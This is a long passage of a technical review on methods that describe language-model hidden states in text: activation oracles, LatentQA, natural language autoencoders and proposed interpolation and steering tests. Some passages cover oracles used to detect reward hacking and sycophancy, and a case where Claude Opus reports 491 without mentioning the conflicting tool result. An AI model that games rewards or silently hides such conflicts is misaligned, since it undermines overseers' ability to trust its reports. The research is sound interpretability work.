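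In 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts, the jumps were sharper in larger models, up to 7 billion parameters, and became sharper during training. Networks with random weights had almost straight curves, so the jumps were a result of training.

These results may not carry over directly to the photograph describer. Jumps were gentler when the researchers blended states after layer 7 of Qwen2-1.5B, and Lancaster's states come from much deeper in Gemma. Janiak and colleagues found similar regions in several other model families but name Gemma as a notable exception. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) later found them in Gemma-2-9B. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, they rotated early states of that model and five others without changing the states' length, and small rotations had little effect on the output.

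They also compared single directions, such as one for wealth and one for gender, with mixtures of the two. If $u$ and $v$ are the amounts of each direction, scaled so that 1 is just enough to change the output by a set amount, the mixtures that do the same lie on the curve

$$|u|^p + |v|^p = 1$$

A model that responded only to the total size of the change would give $p = 2$, a circle. For wealth and gender, the best fit was $p = 2.40$, which means an equal mixture has to be $2^{1/2 - 1/2.4}$ times as large as a single direction, or about 6% larger, to produce the same response. Random directions gave a $p$ of about 2. This small effect suggests that these models respond a little less to a mixture of concepts than to either concept alone.

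Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, moved along circles through pairs of hidden states, which keeps the length fixed, and measured how quickly the output of a few later layers changed. They found a barrier between two real states, a stretch where a small step produced a large change. Artificial states with similar overall statistics usually had no barrier between them. The height of the barrier distinguished real pairs from artificial ones with a score of 0.938 to 0.996, where 0.5 is guessing. Realistic statistics are therefore not enough to make a layer respond to a vector as it would to a real state.

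Some blends do not produce abrupt changes. *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous* (2025) mixed the input embeddings of "apples" and "bananas" and found that models treated the result as a proper concept, though no word exists for it. This is compatible with Janiak and colleagues' finding that changes are gradual between similar prompts, since apples and bananas are similar.

### From a smooth description to a meaningful structure

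People often take a smooth path as evidence that a model organises its vectors by meaning. *Beyond Gaussian Bottlenecks* (2026), for example, blends the vectors of two scenes, observes that the predicted depth maps change smoothly, and concludes that the vectors form a meaningful space. Applied to a describer, the argument would go like this:

1. As the state moves from the dog to the horse, the description changes gradually.
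2. The description changes gradually because the target's states have intermediate meanings along the way.
3. The target uses those intermediate states as the description suggests.
4. So the target has a meaningful structure between the dog and the horse.

The first premise is easy to test. The second runs into the objection that a smooth reader gives smooth output for any input. Lancaster's adapter is two matrices with a GELU between them, and the slope of a GELU never exceeds 1.13. If $\|W\|$ is the most that a matrix $W$ can stretch a vector, then the soft tokens $e$ for two inputs $x$ and $y$ satisfy

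$$\|e(x) - e(y)\| \le 1.13\,\|W_2\|\,\|W_1\|\,\|x - y\|$$

A small step in the input can therefore move the soft tokens only a limited distance, whether the endpoints are photographs, random noise or states from an untrained network. This limit may be loose, so it doesn't guarantee that the descriptions will change gradually, but it does mean that gradual change needs a comparison. A researcher could blend pairs of noise vectors with the same length as centred states and see whether their descriptions change just as gradually.

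An abrupt change is also hard to attribute. A jump from "dog" to "horse" may come from a border inside the describer, Qwen3-0.6B. Janiak and colleagues found sharp borders in Qwen2-0.5B, a related language model of about the same size.

The third premise fails if the target treats blends differently from the describer. Suppose the description changes from "a dog" to "a dog and a horse" to "a horse", while the target switches directly from one animal to the other. The description would then misrepresent how the target handles the states in between, even if both photographs had accurate captions.

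Interpolation is of some use in checking whether a describer merely repeats stored captions. *Sampling Generative Networks* says it often serves this purpose for image generators. A lookup program could only jump from one stored sentence to another along the line between two photographs.

### Putting the blend back into the target

A stronger test would give the same blend to the describer and the target, then check whether the description and the target's answer switch at the same point. No published experiment appears to do this with a describer, so the following is a proposal.

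With gemma, the researcher would pair each photograph with the same question, such as "What animal is this?", and mix the layer-47 states position by position. The mixing has to include the question's positions, because by layer 47 they already contain information from the image. Gemma's remaining layers would then compute an answer from the blend. The describer would receive the average over the blended image positions, which equals the blend of the two original averages.

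For each pair of photographs, the researcher would record the value of $a$ at which "horse" becomes more likely than "dog" in gemma's answer and in the description. One match near $a = 0.5$ would be weak evidence of faithfulness, since any two roughly symmetrical systems switch near the middle. Pairs where gemma switches early or late are more informative. If the description switches early when gemma does and late when gemma does, it is following something that affects gemma's answer. If the description always switches near the middle, it probably reflects the proportions of the mixture.

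Finlayson and colleagues have run the target model's half of this test. They moved Llama's states along a direction from English to Chinese and recorded the script of the most likely next token. The output changed from English to Chinese as the state crossed the barrier between two regions. They then used the regions to choose how far to push each state. On text unlike the material used for tuning, 6.6% of outputs were still not Chinese, compared with 8.2% when pushing every state by the best fixed amount. This modest improvement means that the barriers help to predict what the model will write. A describer trained on the same layer could be given the same states to see whether its sentences change from English topics or wording to Chinese ones at the same barrier.

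## What the describer adds from its own knowledge

Swapping and blending hidden states can show that a description depends on the state, but the description may still contain facts from the describer's own memory. If the describer mentions France when the target model processes a text about Paris, a reader can't tell from the description whether the target model represented France or the describer read only Paris from the state and added the country itself.

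In the second case, the describer recovers a name $n$ from the state $h$ and looks up the country $c$ in its own weights:

$$P(c \mid h) = \sum_n P(n \mid h)\,P_{\text{describer}}(c \mid n)$$

A describer may read only a name from the target's hidden state and add the country from its own knowledge. Swapping in a state with a different name changes the country in the description, so this describer passes every swap test. But its description doesn't show which country the target associates with the name. To tell whether the country came from the target's state or from the describer's own knowledge, a researcher needs names that the two models associate with different facts.

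### Questions that the text alone can answer

*Do Natural Language Descriptions of Model Activations Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025; revised for the ICML conference in 2026) reports experiments of this kind. Privileged information here means knowledge that someone can get only by inspecting a model's internals.

The first experiment used six sets of questions from earlier tests of describers, such as which currency a country uses or which company makes a product. Llama-3.1-8B and Ministral-8B each described its own hidden states. For comparison, an ordinary copy of each model answered the same questions from the original text, without being given the hidden states.

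| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Ministral-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Describer trained as in LatentQA | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Ordinary model with the text | 0.64 | 0.68 |

On average, neither method beat the model that was given the text itself. A describer can therefore score well on these questions even if it gets nothing from the target except the text. The result doesn't show that the describers ignored the states, which were their only access to the text.

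Li and colleagues also showed that a describer could work this way. They trained each model to reconstruct the text from the layer 15 states at every token position, and the reconstructions were almost word for word. An ordinary copy of Ministral that answered from the reconstructed text averaged 0.68 across the six sets, compared with 0.61 for the describer.

### Invented people

For a stricter test, Li and colleagues invented 72 people, each with a home country and a favourite food, drink, music genre, sport and board game. They fine-tuned the target on about 36,000 short biographies and interviews, but did not teach the describer about these people. The target then processed only "My name is" and a person's name, and the describer had to complete phrases such as "The country of origin for".

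They made three versions of the facts. In the original, Mohammad Aziz comes from Pakistan and likes cricket, which a model might guess from his name. In the shuffled version he comes from France and likes skiing. In the fantasy version the names and facts are all new, so that Gravos Brixuna comes from Veloria and plays Zephyrball. Averaging the published scores for Llama over the six attributes gives:

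| Method | Original | Shuffled | Fantasy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describer trained as in LatentQA | 0.33 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| Patchscopes | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| Ordinary model with the text | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

The describers did best when a stereotype gave the right answer. Patchscopes kept some of its score on the shuffled facts, but it gets 32 tries, one from each of the describer's layers, and is marked correct if any of them is right. When Li and colleagues gave an ordinary model the same number of tries without any hidden states, it averaged 0.08.

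They then graded the shuffled run against the original facts. The target had learned, for example, that Aziz was French. The LatentQA-trained describer named the country that suited the person's name 94% of the time and the country the target had learned 3% of the time.

Li and colleagues conclude that the describer was using its own knowledge. This is the most likely explanation, but the target started from the same pretrained Llama and probably also associated the name Aziz with Pakistan before it learned otherwise. That association may have remained in the target's hidden states after fine-tuning, and the describer could have read it from them.

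Another of their experiments avoids this problem. They taught the describer about an enlarged fantasy world of 200 people and gave it states from an ordinary Llama model that had not been trained on that world. A describer that only translated the target's knowledge should have scored zero, but this one averaged 0.27. When the target had also learned the fantasy facts, a describer trained in the same way averaged 0.24 on people left out of the describer's training. The target's knowledge made no visible difference to the score. Both averages probably include lucky guesses, because each attribute had at most ten possible answers.

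The zeros in the fantasy column are harder to interpret. The target had learned the facts, since it completed sentences such as "Gravos Brixuna is from" correctly for 50% to 92% of people, depending on the attribute. But it may retrieve a person's favourite sport only when the text requires it, and "My name is" doesn't. In the enlarged fantasy world, a probe trained on the target's states averaged 0.25 on people left out of its training, compared with about 0.10 for blind guessing. The states seem to have held a little of this information, so a better describer might have scored above zero, but probably not by much.

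Some evidence also suggests that describers can report facts they haven't learned. In one test, the target processed a list of attributes followed by "Their name is", and the describer had learned to link those attributes to different people than the target had. When given states from the target's last layers, the describer still produced part of the right name in up to 14% of cases, though never the full name. Li and colleagues point out that the two models share most of their weights, so inserting the state into the same layer of the describer largely lets it finish the target's computation. A small describer from another family wouldn't have that advantage.

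Activation Oracles provide a stronger counterexample. In Balasubramanian and Feizi's comparison, an oracle usually identified the target's secret word, even though its own training contained no information about which word that was. But the secrets were ordinary words, and each target's only purpose was to hint at its word. The oracle only had to recognise a familiar concept that the target was actively using, which is easier than inferring from a person's name that they play Zephyrball.

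Li and colleagues argue that an accurate description can create an illusion of interpretability without controls for what information the describer and the target each have, but they don't reject describers. All their describers were about as large as the targets.

A describer can also take content from the question it is asked. When the target processed a phrase about a New Zealand coin and the question included the claim that the currency must be the shekel, the describer answered that it was "indeed the Shekel". Lancaster's photograph describer receives no question, so it can't pick up content in this way.

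### Invented patients' names

A describer's own knowledge can also produce false details. Zhao and colleagues counted these directly in a medical test for AVPO, which reconstructs the text before a separate model answers questions about it. The target, Llama-3.1-8B, processed 250 one-sentence patient summaries, each including a name. Llama was also the describer in every case, so the results are for self-description.

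| Method | Correct name | Invented name |
|---|---|---|
| Universal Activation Verbalizer | 8% | 87% |
| Activation Oracles | 1% | 99% |
| LatentQA | 9% | 90% |
| AVPO before DPO | 0% | 6% |
| AVPO after four rounds of DPO | 3% | 10% |

The three older methods almost always gave a name, and it was almost always wrong. Their training questions nearly always had an answer, so training did little to teach them to leave one out. AVPO usually omitted the name, but after DPO, the names it did give were still wrong about three times out of four.

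Part of AVPO's advantage may come from the separate answering model. When given no text, that model invented no names, so it could decline to answer when a reconstruction contained no names. Older describers have to answer directly from the hidden state. A useful test would measure how often older describers invent names when their training includes questions whose correct answer is "the text doesn't say".

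Zhao and colleagues don't report invented names for their 0.6B and 4B describers. A smaller model knows fewer names, but it needs to know only one common name to fill in a missing one.

### Activation Oracles in practice

*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports similar problems with the publicly released oracles for Qwen3. Their answers were often too vague to be wrong, and they confidently invented details when asked to be specific. Many apparent successes came from what the paper calls text inversion, in which the oracle recovers the words near the chosen position and paraphrases them.

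The researchers designed three tasks in which the oracles' own knowledge couldn't help, and the oracles did little or no better than chance. One task was to predict the answer to an arithmetic problem before the target model wrote it. The oracle kept giving the same few numbers, including 10 and 12, even when the answer was −8,369.

Another task used phrases that appeared word for word in the target's reasoning about both versions of a problem, one complete and one missing key information. The hidden states for these phrases differed because the earlier text differed, but the oracle classified both versions the same way in 53 of 54 cases.

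The oracle's own knowledge was most obvious on topics that Chinese models tend to censor. Qwen3-32B often refuses to discuss the persecution of Falun Gong or answers falsely, although its weights contain the facts. An oracle made from Qwen3-32B contains them too, so when it reports that the target is hiding something, it may be drawing only on its own weights and not on the target's hidden states. On some of these questions, the oracle revealed more without hidden states than with them, apparently because fine-tuning it to answer questions had weakened its censorship.

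The oracles did better on tasks closer to their training. They could choose between plausible explanations of why the target was about to change its reasoning. When researchers made small changes to the target's states, the oracles detected them before the target's text changed.

Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, changed the training to address some of these problems. Their most effective change was a new set of training questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 split the target's written reasoning in two and wrote a question about the second part, choosing one that would be hard to answer from the words of the first part but might be answerable from the states behind them. The researchers also trained the oracle on text the target had written, supplied states from five neighbouring layers, and gave the inserted states more weight.

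Together, these changes raised the score on their benchmark from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance. The new questions alone raised it to 0.310. The score on the part that measures invented details improved from 68.8% to 84.6%, but Bauer and colleagues say the oracles still hallucinate frequently.

Bauer and colleagues also dispute one of the earlier failures. The released oracle had seemed unable to detect when the target was adjusting its answer to please the user. They found that oracles made from Qwen tend to answer "No" to everything, which gave an accuracy of 0.50 on their version of the task. But the probability of "Yes" still helped separate the cases, with an AUC of 0.83. This means that a random case where "Yes" was correct got a higher probability of "Yes" than a random case where "No" was correct 83% of the time. The default "No" may not explain the whole failure, though, because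 the earlier researchers had also calculated an AUC, which was only 0.60, on a different test with 20 prompts.

To filter out invented details, Bauer and colleagues recommend asking the oracle the same question ten times and keeping an answer only if at least eight attempts agree. On the secret-word task, this raised accuracy from 46.6% to 94.3% but kept only 19.4% of the cases. The method removes guesses that vary between attempts, but it wouldn't remove a fact that the describer consistently supplies from its own knowledge. For example, Li and colleagues' describer might well have answered "Pakistan" for Mohammad Aziz all ten times.

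An oracle's training also affects what it fails to report. Fornasiere, Menon and colleagues found that an oracle made from a model with an unwanted behaviour struggled to detect the same behaviour in other models. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) compares two oracles that differ only in their training data. The first was better at detecting reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored), with an AUC of 0.950 compared with 0.808, while the second was better at detecting excessive agreement with users, with 0.829 compared with 0.763. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes between whether a concept is present in the state and whether the oracle can put it into words.

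### Whether a small describer is safer because it knows less

These results seem to favour small describers. A 0.6-billion-parameter model stores few obscure facts, so if its description includes a correct one, that fact probably came from the hidden state. Li and colleagues' fantasy experiments partly support this reasoning. The describer gave no correct facts about the invented people until it was trained on their world, and then it gave correct answers that the target couldn't have supplied.

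How much a correct detail tells us depends on how easy it is to guess. Suppose the describer reads a detail from the state in a share $r$ of cases, and otherwise guesses it correctly with probability $g$. The probability that a correct detail came from the state is then

$$\frac{r}{r + (1-r)\,g}$$

Let $r$ be 0.1. If a describer guesses patients' names correctly once in a thousand attempts, then $g = 0.001$, and there is a 99% probability that a correct name came from the state. A patient's sex is much easier to guess. In the AVPO test, the answering model got it right 70% of the time with no text. With $g = 0.7$, the probability falls to 14%. The argument therefore works only for rare details, because even a very small model can do well on common ones.

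Training also adds information that the describer's original language model lacked. Lancaster's adapter was trained on captions, and UAV's describers on questions and answers. A fact that was rare in Qwen3-0.6B's original training data may be common in this added data. Any estimate of $g$ must therefore come from the complete describer after training.

A larger problem is that the formula applies only to correct details, and a reader often doesn't know which details are correct. In the medical test, UAV gave 87 invented names for every 8 correct ones. The correct names very probably came from the state, but a reader who saw only the descriptions could not have picked them out.

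A describer that knows less may also read less from the hidden state. UAV's scores fell as its describers got smaller, but those scores combine reading and guessing, so they don't give $r$ directly. If $r$ falls too, correct details become better evidence only if $g$ falls faster. Asking describers of each size the same questions without giving them a hidden state would give a rough estimate of $g$.

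A small model that fails to recover a rare detail may replace it with a familiar one. Li and colleagues trained T5-Base (about 220 million parameters) to reconstruct text from a single hidden state of Llama-3.1-8B. T5-Base turned "after moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005" into "after moving to the Emirates Stadium in 2005". Pizza Hut Park was a football stadium in Texas, and the Emirates is a much better-known one in London. The reconstruction kept the event, the kind of place and the year, which makes the wrong stadium more believable.

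Size doesn't fully explain these errors, because Llama itself replaced Pizza Hut Park with the Toyota Center when reading the same kind of state. T5-Base's reconstructions were more accurate than Llama's overall. These are only a few published examples, but they show that a small describer can omit a rare name or replace it with a common one.

Even a rare detail that did come from the state may be weak evidence of the target's knowledge. If the input mentions Pizza Hut Park and the describer reports it correctly, the state has preserved part of the input. The description reveals the target's own knowledge only if the detail was missing from the input and couldn't be inferred from it.

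This argument depends on the describer's knowledge, and size is only a rough guide to that. Li and colleagues suggest using facts newer than the describer's training data. An 8-billion-parameter describer trained before an election can't have learned who won, but it can still write the winner's name. The researcher then has a describer that lacks one particular fact but is no worse at reading or writing.

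### Testing knowledge and size separately

An experiment could test whether smaller describers add less of their own knowledge. The researcher would invent several hundred people and teach the target a random country for each. Before its usual training on general text, the describer would learn a different random country for some of these people and nothing about the others. The target would then process a sentence about each person that doesn't reveal the country, and the describer would have to name the country.

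| What the target learned | What the describer learned | Answer read from the target's state | Answer from the describer's memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | Nothing | France | A guess or no answer |
| France | Chile | France | Chile |
| Nothing | Chile | No answer | Chile |

The condition with two conflicting countries is the most informative, because the answer shows which model the country came from. Since countries are assigned to names at random, stereotypes about a name can't help the describer guess. A probe should first confirm that the target's states contain the country. Otherwise, a failure to answer "France" could mean that the states didn't contain it.

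The researcher would repeat this with describers of 0.6, 4 and 14 billion parameters, keeping the target and the training data fixed. If small describers are safer, they should answer "Chile" less often than large ones while answering "France" about as often. If they also answer "France" less often, their ignorance makes their descriptions worse. Repeating the test with invented countries such as Veloria would show whether small describers have more trouble expressing unfamiliar concepts.

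Teaching every describer the same facts removes much of the natural difference in knowledge between small and large models. A second test should therefore use real facts that the target and the 14B describer have learned but the 0.6B describer hasn't. The researcher would compare each describer's answers with and without the target's state. If the state makes the 0.6B describer name the right fact much more often, and the fact can't be inferred from the text, the target is the most likely source of the fact.

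Li and colleagues ran versions of all three conditions in the table, but only with 8-billion-parameter models. They cite the cost of training and leave the effect of size to future work. Zhao and colleagues compare a range of sizes, from 0.6 billion parameters upward, but don't control for what each describer already knows.

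## Whether descriptions track what the larger model computes

A description drawn entirely from the target's hidden state could still be a poor guide to the target's behaviour, because a hidden state can contain information that the target never uses.

### Information a model holds and information it uses

Researchers faced this problem with probes before trained describers existed. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2022) reviews the method and its shortcomings. An accurate probe shows only that the states contain information about a property, such as a word's part of speech.

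Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, proposed removing the property from the states and measuring what happens to the model's performance. A linear probe detects a property by multiplying the state $h$ by a vector of weights $w$. Subtracting the part of $h$ that lies along $w$ leaves that probe with nothing to detect:

$$h' = h - \frac{w \cdot h}{w \cdot w}\,w$$

To test whether a model uses a property, a researcher can train a linear probe to detect it in the hidden states, then remove the direction the probe relies on. Other directions may carry the same property, so the researcher trains a new probe on the altered states, removes its direction too, and repeats until a probe does no better than guessing. The model then finishes its computation from what is left. If the output stays the same, the model probably wasn't using the property, at least in a form that a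 linear probe can detect. Elazar and colleagues tested BERT, a language model that predicts missing words, and found no correlation between how accurately a probe detected a property and how much the task depended on it.

*Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (2021) contrasts amnesic methods, which only remove information, with methods that change it into something else. Changing "dog" to "horse" inside a state is more informative because the model should then give a specific new answer. After a removal, the model may fail simply because the state was damaged.

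Neither test appears to have been run on Lancaster's photograph describer. Its scores depend on gemma's state at layer 47, not on the 13 layers after it. If someone replaced the weights in those 13 layers with random numbers, gemma would produce gibberish, but the describer would write the same captions and get the same median rank of 25. The captions would therefore score just as well if gemma's output didn't depend on any of the objects they name.

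Descriptions of the states at image positions also can't show which object matters for a particular answer. If a user uploads a photograph of a dog on a sofa, Gemma might rely on the sofa to answer whether it was taken indoors, and on the dog to answer a question about a pet. When the question comes after the photograph, the states at the image positions are the same in both cases, so the describer writes "A dog on a sofa" both times.

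### Training models to predict the results of interventions

Descriptions might follow the target's computation more closely if training used the results of interventions instead of captions. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*. (They are not the group that tested describers on invented people.) They fine-tuned language models, called explainers, on three tasks.

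In the feature task, the explainer receives a direction $v$ from the target's hidden states and has to describe the inputs that activate it, for instance "city names". The training directions came from a sparse autoencoder, and their labels came from an automated labelling system. Full hidden states have no such labels, so another model predicts how active $v$ should be on each token $t$ if the description $E$ is right, written $\hat a_t(E)$. The score is the correlation between this prediction and the real activity:

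$$\mathrm{corr}_t\big(\langle h_t, v\rangle,\ \hat a_t(E)\big)$$

The target in the main experiment was Llama-3.1-8B. All scores are out of 100.

| Explainer | Agreement with feature labels | Full hidden states | Differences between two states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (the target) | 76.2 | 49.7 | 32.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 49.3 | 32.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.1 | 46.9 | 29.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 | 12.3 |
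| Llama-3.1-70B, random starting projection | 63.9 | 12.6 | 12.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, aligned starting projection | 74.1 | 33.8 | 20.6 |
| Label of the nearest training feature | 58.5 | 38.9 | 18.5 |

The target explained itself better than Qwen3-8B or the 70B model did, although the 70B model has almost nine times as many parameters. But close relatives of the target did about as well as the target. When Gemma-2-9B was the target, its instruction-tuned version scored 57 on the labels and Gemma-2-9B scored only 43. Having similar hidden states seems to help, along with some skill at following instructions. The labels are also unreliable. In a manual check of 100 descriptions that scored zero, poor labels accounted for about 43%, and only about 27% were clear errors by the explainer.

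A perfect score on this task would show that the explainer can identify what activates the direction, but not that the target uses it. The patching task does test use. The target completes a sentence such as "Paris is the capital of" while the researchers replace some of its states with states from "Rome is the capital of". The explainer gets the original sentence and the inserted vector, and must predict whether the target's answer will change and what it will be.

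In the hint task, the target answers a multiple-choice question that ends with a hint, such as "The answer is B". The explainer has to predict what the target would answer without the hint. The table gives the share of fully correct predictions.

| Target | Explainer | Patching | Patching, no inserted vector | Removing a hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B | 64.0% | 59.9% | 83.4% |
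| Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 54.1% | not reported | 58.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 48.6% | 45.2% | 63.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | 41.7% | not reported | 56.7% |

Each model again explained itself better than the other models did, but only after training. Without training, Qwen got 5% right on patching and 9% on hints. It predicted in only 8.6% of cases that removing the hint would change the answer, although the researchers had chosen the questions so that about half of the answers changed.

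### Why a smaller model can still recover text

These results seem to conflict with *Universal Activation Verbalizer*, in which a 4-billion-parameter Qwen described Llama-3.1-8B's states almost as well as Llama did. The difference in task explains part of the discrepancy. The right answer to a question about a passage is the same whichever model processed it, while the right answer in the hint task depends on how easily a hint sways a particular model.

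The hint task also involves no hidden state, since the explainer gets only the question and the hint as text. Qwen's 25-point lead over Llama therefore can't come from reading Qwen's states better. A fine-tuned copy of Qwen keeps much of the original's knowledge and many of its tendencies, which help it predict the original's answers. Reading the states also explains little of Qwen's lead on the patching task, because without the inserted vector its score fell by only four points and was still higher than Llama's score with the vector.

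However, the difference in task isn't a sufficient explanation, because Qwen3-8B also did much worse than Llama at describing the inputs that activate a direction, which is fairly similar to recovering text. How the models are connected probably matters as well. Li, Guo and colleagues gave the explainer one soft token, and the external models' linear projections started from random weights. (They say they used a projection for Qwen because the models' vectors differ in length, but their appendix gives a length of 4,096 for both.) *Universal Activation Verbalizer* used 64 soft tokens and a much larger adapter with its own training stage.

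The 70B model's results show how much the projection can matter. In one version, the researchers first trained it to turn the 8B model's states into the 70B model's states for the same text. This closed 84% of the gap on feature labels, 56% on full hidden states and 39% on differences between states, compared with an 8B explainer trained by the same LoRA method.

Self-description therefore seems to have two advantages: the describer already works with vectors like the target's, and it behaves like the target. A good adapter can partly make up for an external describer's different vectors, but it can't make the describer behave like the target. Recovering a passage requires only compatible vectors, so a small external describer can do it well.

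None of these explainers was much smaller than its target, so the effect of size on the patching and hint tasks is unknown. A small describer would probably do especially badly on the hint task, because predicting how an 8-billion-parameter model will answer an exam question is easier with roughly the same knowledge, which a 0.6-billion-parameter model lacks. Training Qwen3-0.6B with a large adapter on patching results would directly test the effect of size.

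### Scoring a description by rebuilding the state

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) pairs a describer, which turns a hidden state into text, with a reconstructor, which tries to rebuild the state from the text alone. Its main training needs no correct captions or reference answers. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) built NLAs at Anthropic for three Claude models and several open ones. The describer and reconstructor both start as copies of the target model, but the reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one the state came from.

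If $h$ is the state, $z$ the description and $\mathrm{AR}(z)$ the rebuilt state, training reduces the average squared error:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\,\mathbb{E}_{z}\left[\|h - \mathrm{AR}(z)\|^2\right]$$

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The describer learns by reinforcement learning: it writes several descriptions of each state and becomes more likely to produce the ones that lead to better reconstructions. The paper reports the result as the fraction of variance explained, or FVE, where $\bar h$ is the mean state:

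$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \bar h\|^2}$$

A reconstructor that always produced the mean state would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The Claude NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This objective avoids one problem with training on captions, which rewards "a wolf" even when the target mistakes the animal for a husky. In an NLA, "a husky" should get a higher reward if the state mainly represents a husky, because it would help the reconstructor more. But the objective rewards describing anything that helps reconstruct the state, whether or not the target's later layers use it. Randomizing those layers' weights would change neither the FVE nor Lancaster's captions.

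The style of the descriptions is also weak evidence that they are faithful. Early attempts that started from unmodified copies produced nonsense, so the researchers first trained both models on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each text. An NLA's descriptions can sound like accounts of a model's thinking because these summaries did. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the summaries introduce unknown biases.

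### Editing a description to steer the target

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the target uses what a description names by editing descriptions and putting the change back into the target. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it". Opus usually ended the second line with "rabbit". At the line break, before Opus began the second line, the NLA's description mentioned a rabbit several times.

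The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" throughout the description. The reconstructor turned the original and edited descriptions into two vectors, and the difference between them gave a direction $\Delta$. They added this direction to the real state at the line break, with a strength $\alpha$:

$$h \rightarrow h + \alpha\,\|h\|\,\frac{\Delta}{\|\Delta\|}$$

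The edit steered the rhyme about half the time. At strengths of 0.5 and above, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, but some lines were garbled. A strength of 0.5 is a large change, since the added vector is half as long as the state.

Using only the difference between the two rebuilt vectors cancels errors they share. A stricter test replaces the whole state with the one rebuilt from the edited text. This had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it worked consistently on Claude Haiku 3.5 with an NLA trained at the layer where earlier research had located rhyme planning. So a failed edit may mean only that the researcher chose the wrong layer.

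The paper points out another weakness in the rabbit experiment. The edited description contains "mouse", so the added direction might make the target more likely to write "mouse" without changing any plan. A further experiment avoided this problem. The instructions to Opus 4.6 included a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. Opus almost always gave an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and added the resulting direction at a single token of the formula. Opus then gave odd numbers much more often, and more often than with a random direction. The edit didn't mention which number to write, so this is better evidence that the description named something the target was using. However, the behaviour changed with small details of the prompt, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

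Descriptions can also suggest a cause that researchers can then check with other methods. In one case, researchers rigged a tool to return 492 for a calculation whose answer was 491. Opus reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA's descriptions suggested that Opus had worked out 491 before using the tool. The evidence for this computation came from an attribution graph, which estimates how much each internal feature contributes to an output. In the graph, a feature for numbers ending in 91 outweighed one for numbers ending in 92.

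### The same test with a small describer

A small describer trained on captions has no reconstructor, so it can't directly turn an edited sentence back into a state. A researcher could train a reconstructor for gemma, in which a small text model would process the sentence and a learned map would convert that model's states into a vector of 5,376 numbers. Lancaster's search suggests that a small model's states contain enough information to pick out a photograph, but rebuilding a state is harder than ranking photographs.

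A simpler version needs no reconstructor. The researcher would collect photographs that the describer calls "a horse" and others that it calls "a dog", average the layer-47 vectors in each group, and subtract the dog average from the horse average to get $\Delta$. Lancaster's describer receives an average over $n$ image positions, so adding $\Delta$ at every position moves its input by exactly $\Delta$:

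$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(h_i + \Delta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}h_i + \Delta$$

For a new photograph of a dog, the researcher would first check that the description changes to a horse, then let gemma finish its computation and answer "What animal is this?" If gemma answers "a horse", the describer and gemma respond to the same direction. If only the description changes, the describer may be using information that gemma doesn't use. But gemma may already have copied information about the animal from the image to the question's positions by layer 47, so the researcher should repeat the test at earlier layers before drawing that conclusion.

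The test would need controls. Random directions of the same length should have less effect, and so should directions for other objects. The edit should not change unrelated answers, such as the colour of the sofa. The most useful control would be to edit something the describer invented. If changing an invented basket to an umbrella steers Gemma as well as changing the dog does, then successful steering is weak evidence that the original description was right.

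Neither Lancaster nor Zhao and colleagues appear to have run such a test with a small describer. One reason to try it is that a smaller describer and reconstructor should take much less compute to run. For Gemma-3-27B, the reinforcement learning stage of an NLA took a day and a half on 16 H100 GPUs, and the describer produces about 500 tokens for every state. It isn't clear, though, how much of the state the smaller models could rebuild.

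### Large errors and plausible guesses

An FVE of 0.7 leaves 30% of the variance unexplained, so the typical error is $\sqrt{0.3}$, or about 0.55, of the typical distance between a state and the mean. Many details that an auditor cares about, such as whether a model carried a 3 or a 4 in a sum, may change the state by much less than that. A description can still track such a detail, but a high FVE doesn't show that it does.

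Arithmetic done without written steps is a hard test of whether descriptions track computation. Researchers gave about 900 competition maths problems to Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B, which had to answer without writing out any steps. Publicly released NLAs then described the last state before each answer. The descriptions sometimes mentioned a suitable method or an intermediate value, but rarely a coherent line of reasoning. For Qwen, the states rebuilt from the descriptions were on average further from the real states than a single constant vector was, although much of that error was a bias common to all the problems.

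The describers may also have recovered roughly what the problem was and what the target was about to answer, then made up steps to connect them. The real descriptions didn't lead to better reconstructions than made-up reasoning based on the problem and the answer did.

One problem shows how convincing a guess can be. Gemma had to find the smallest positive $n$ for which $2^n + 1$ and $2^n - 1$ are both composite. The answer is 6, but Gemma answered 561. The description mentioned a search for the smallest "pseudoprime", and 561 is the smallest Carmichael number, a kind of pseudoprime. When the researchers edited the description to mention powers of two and steered Gemma with the difference between the two versions, it answered 6.

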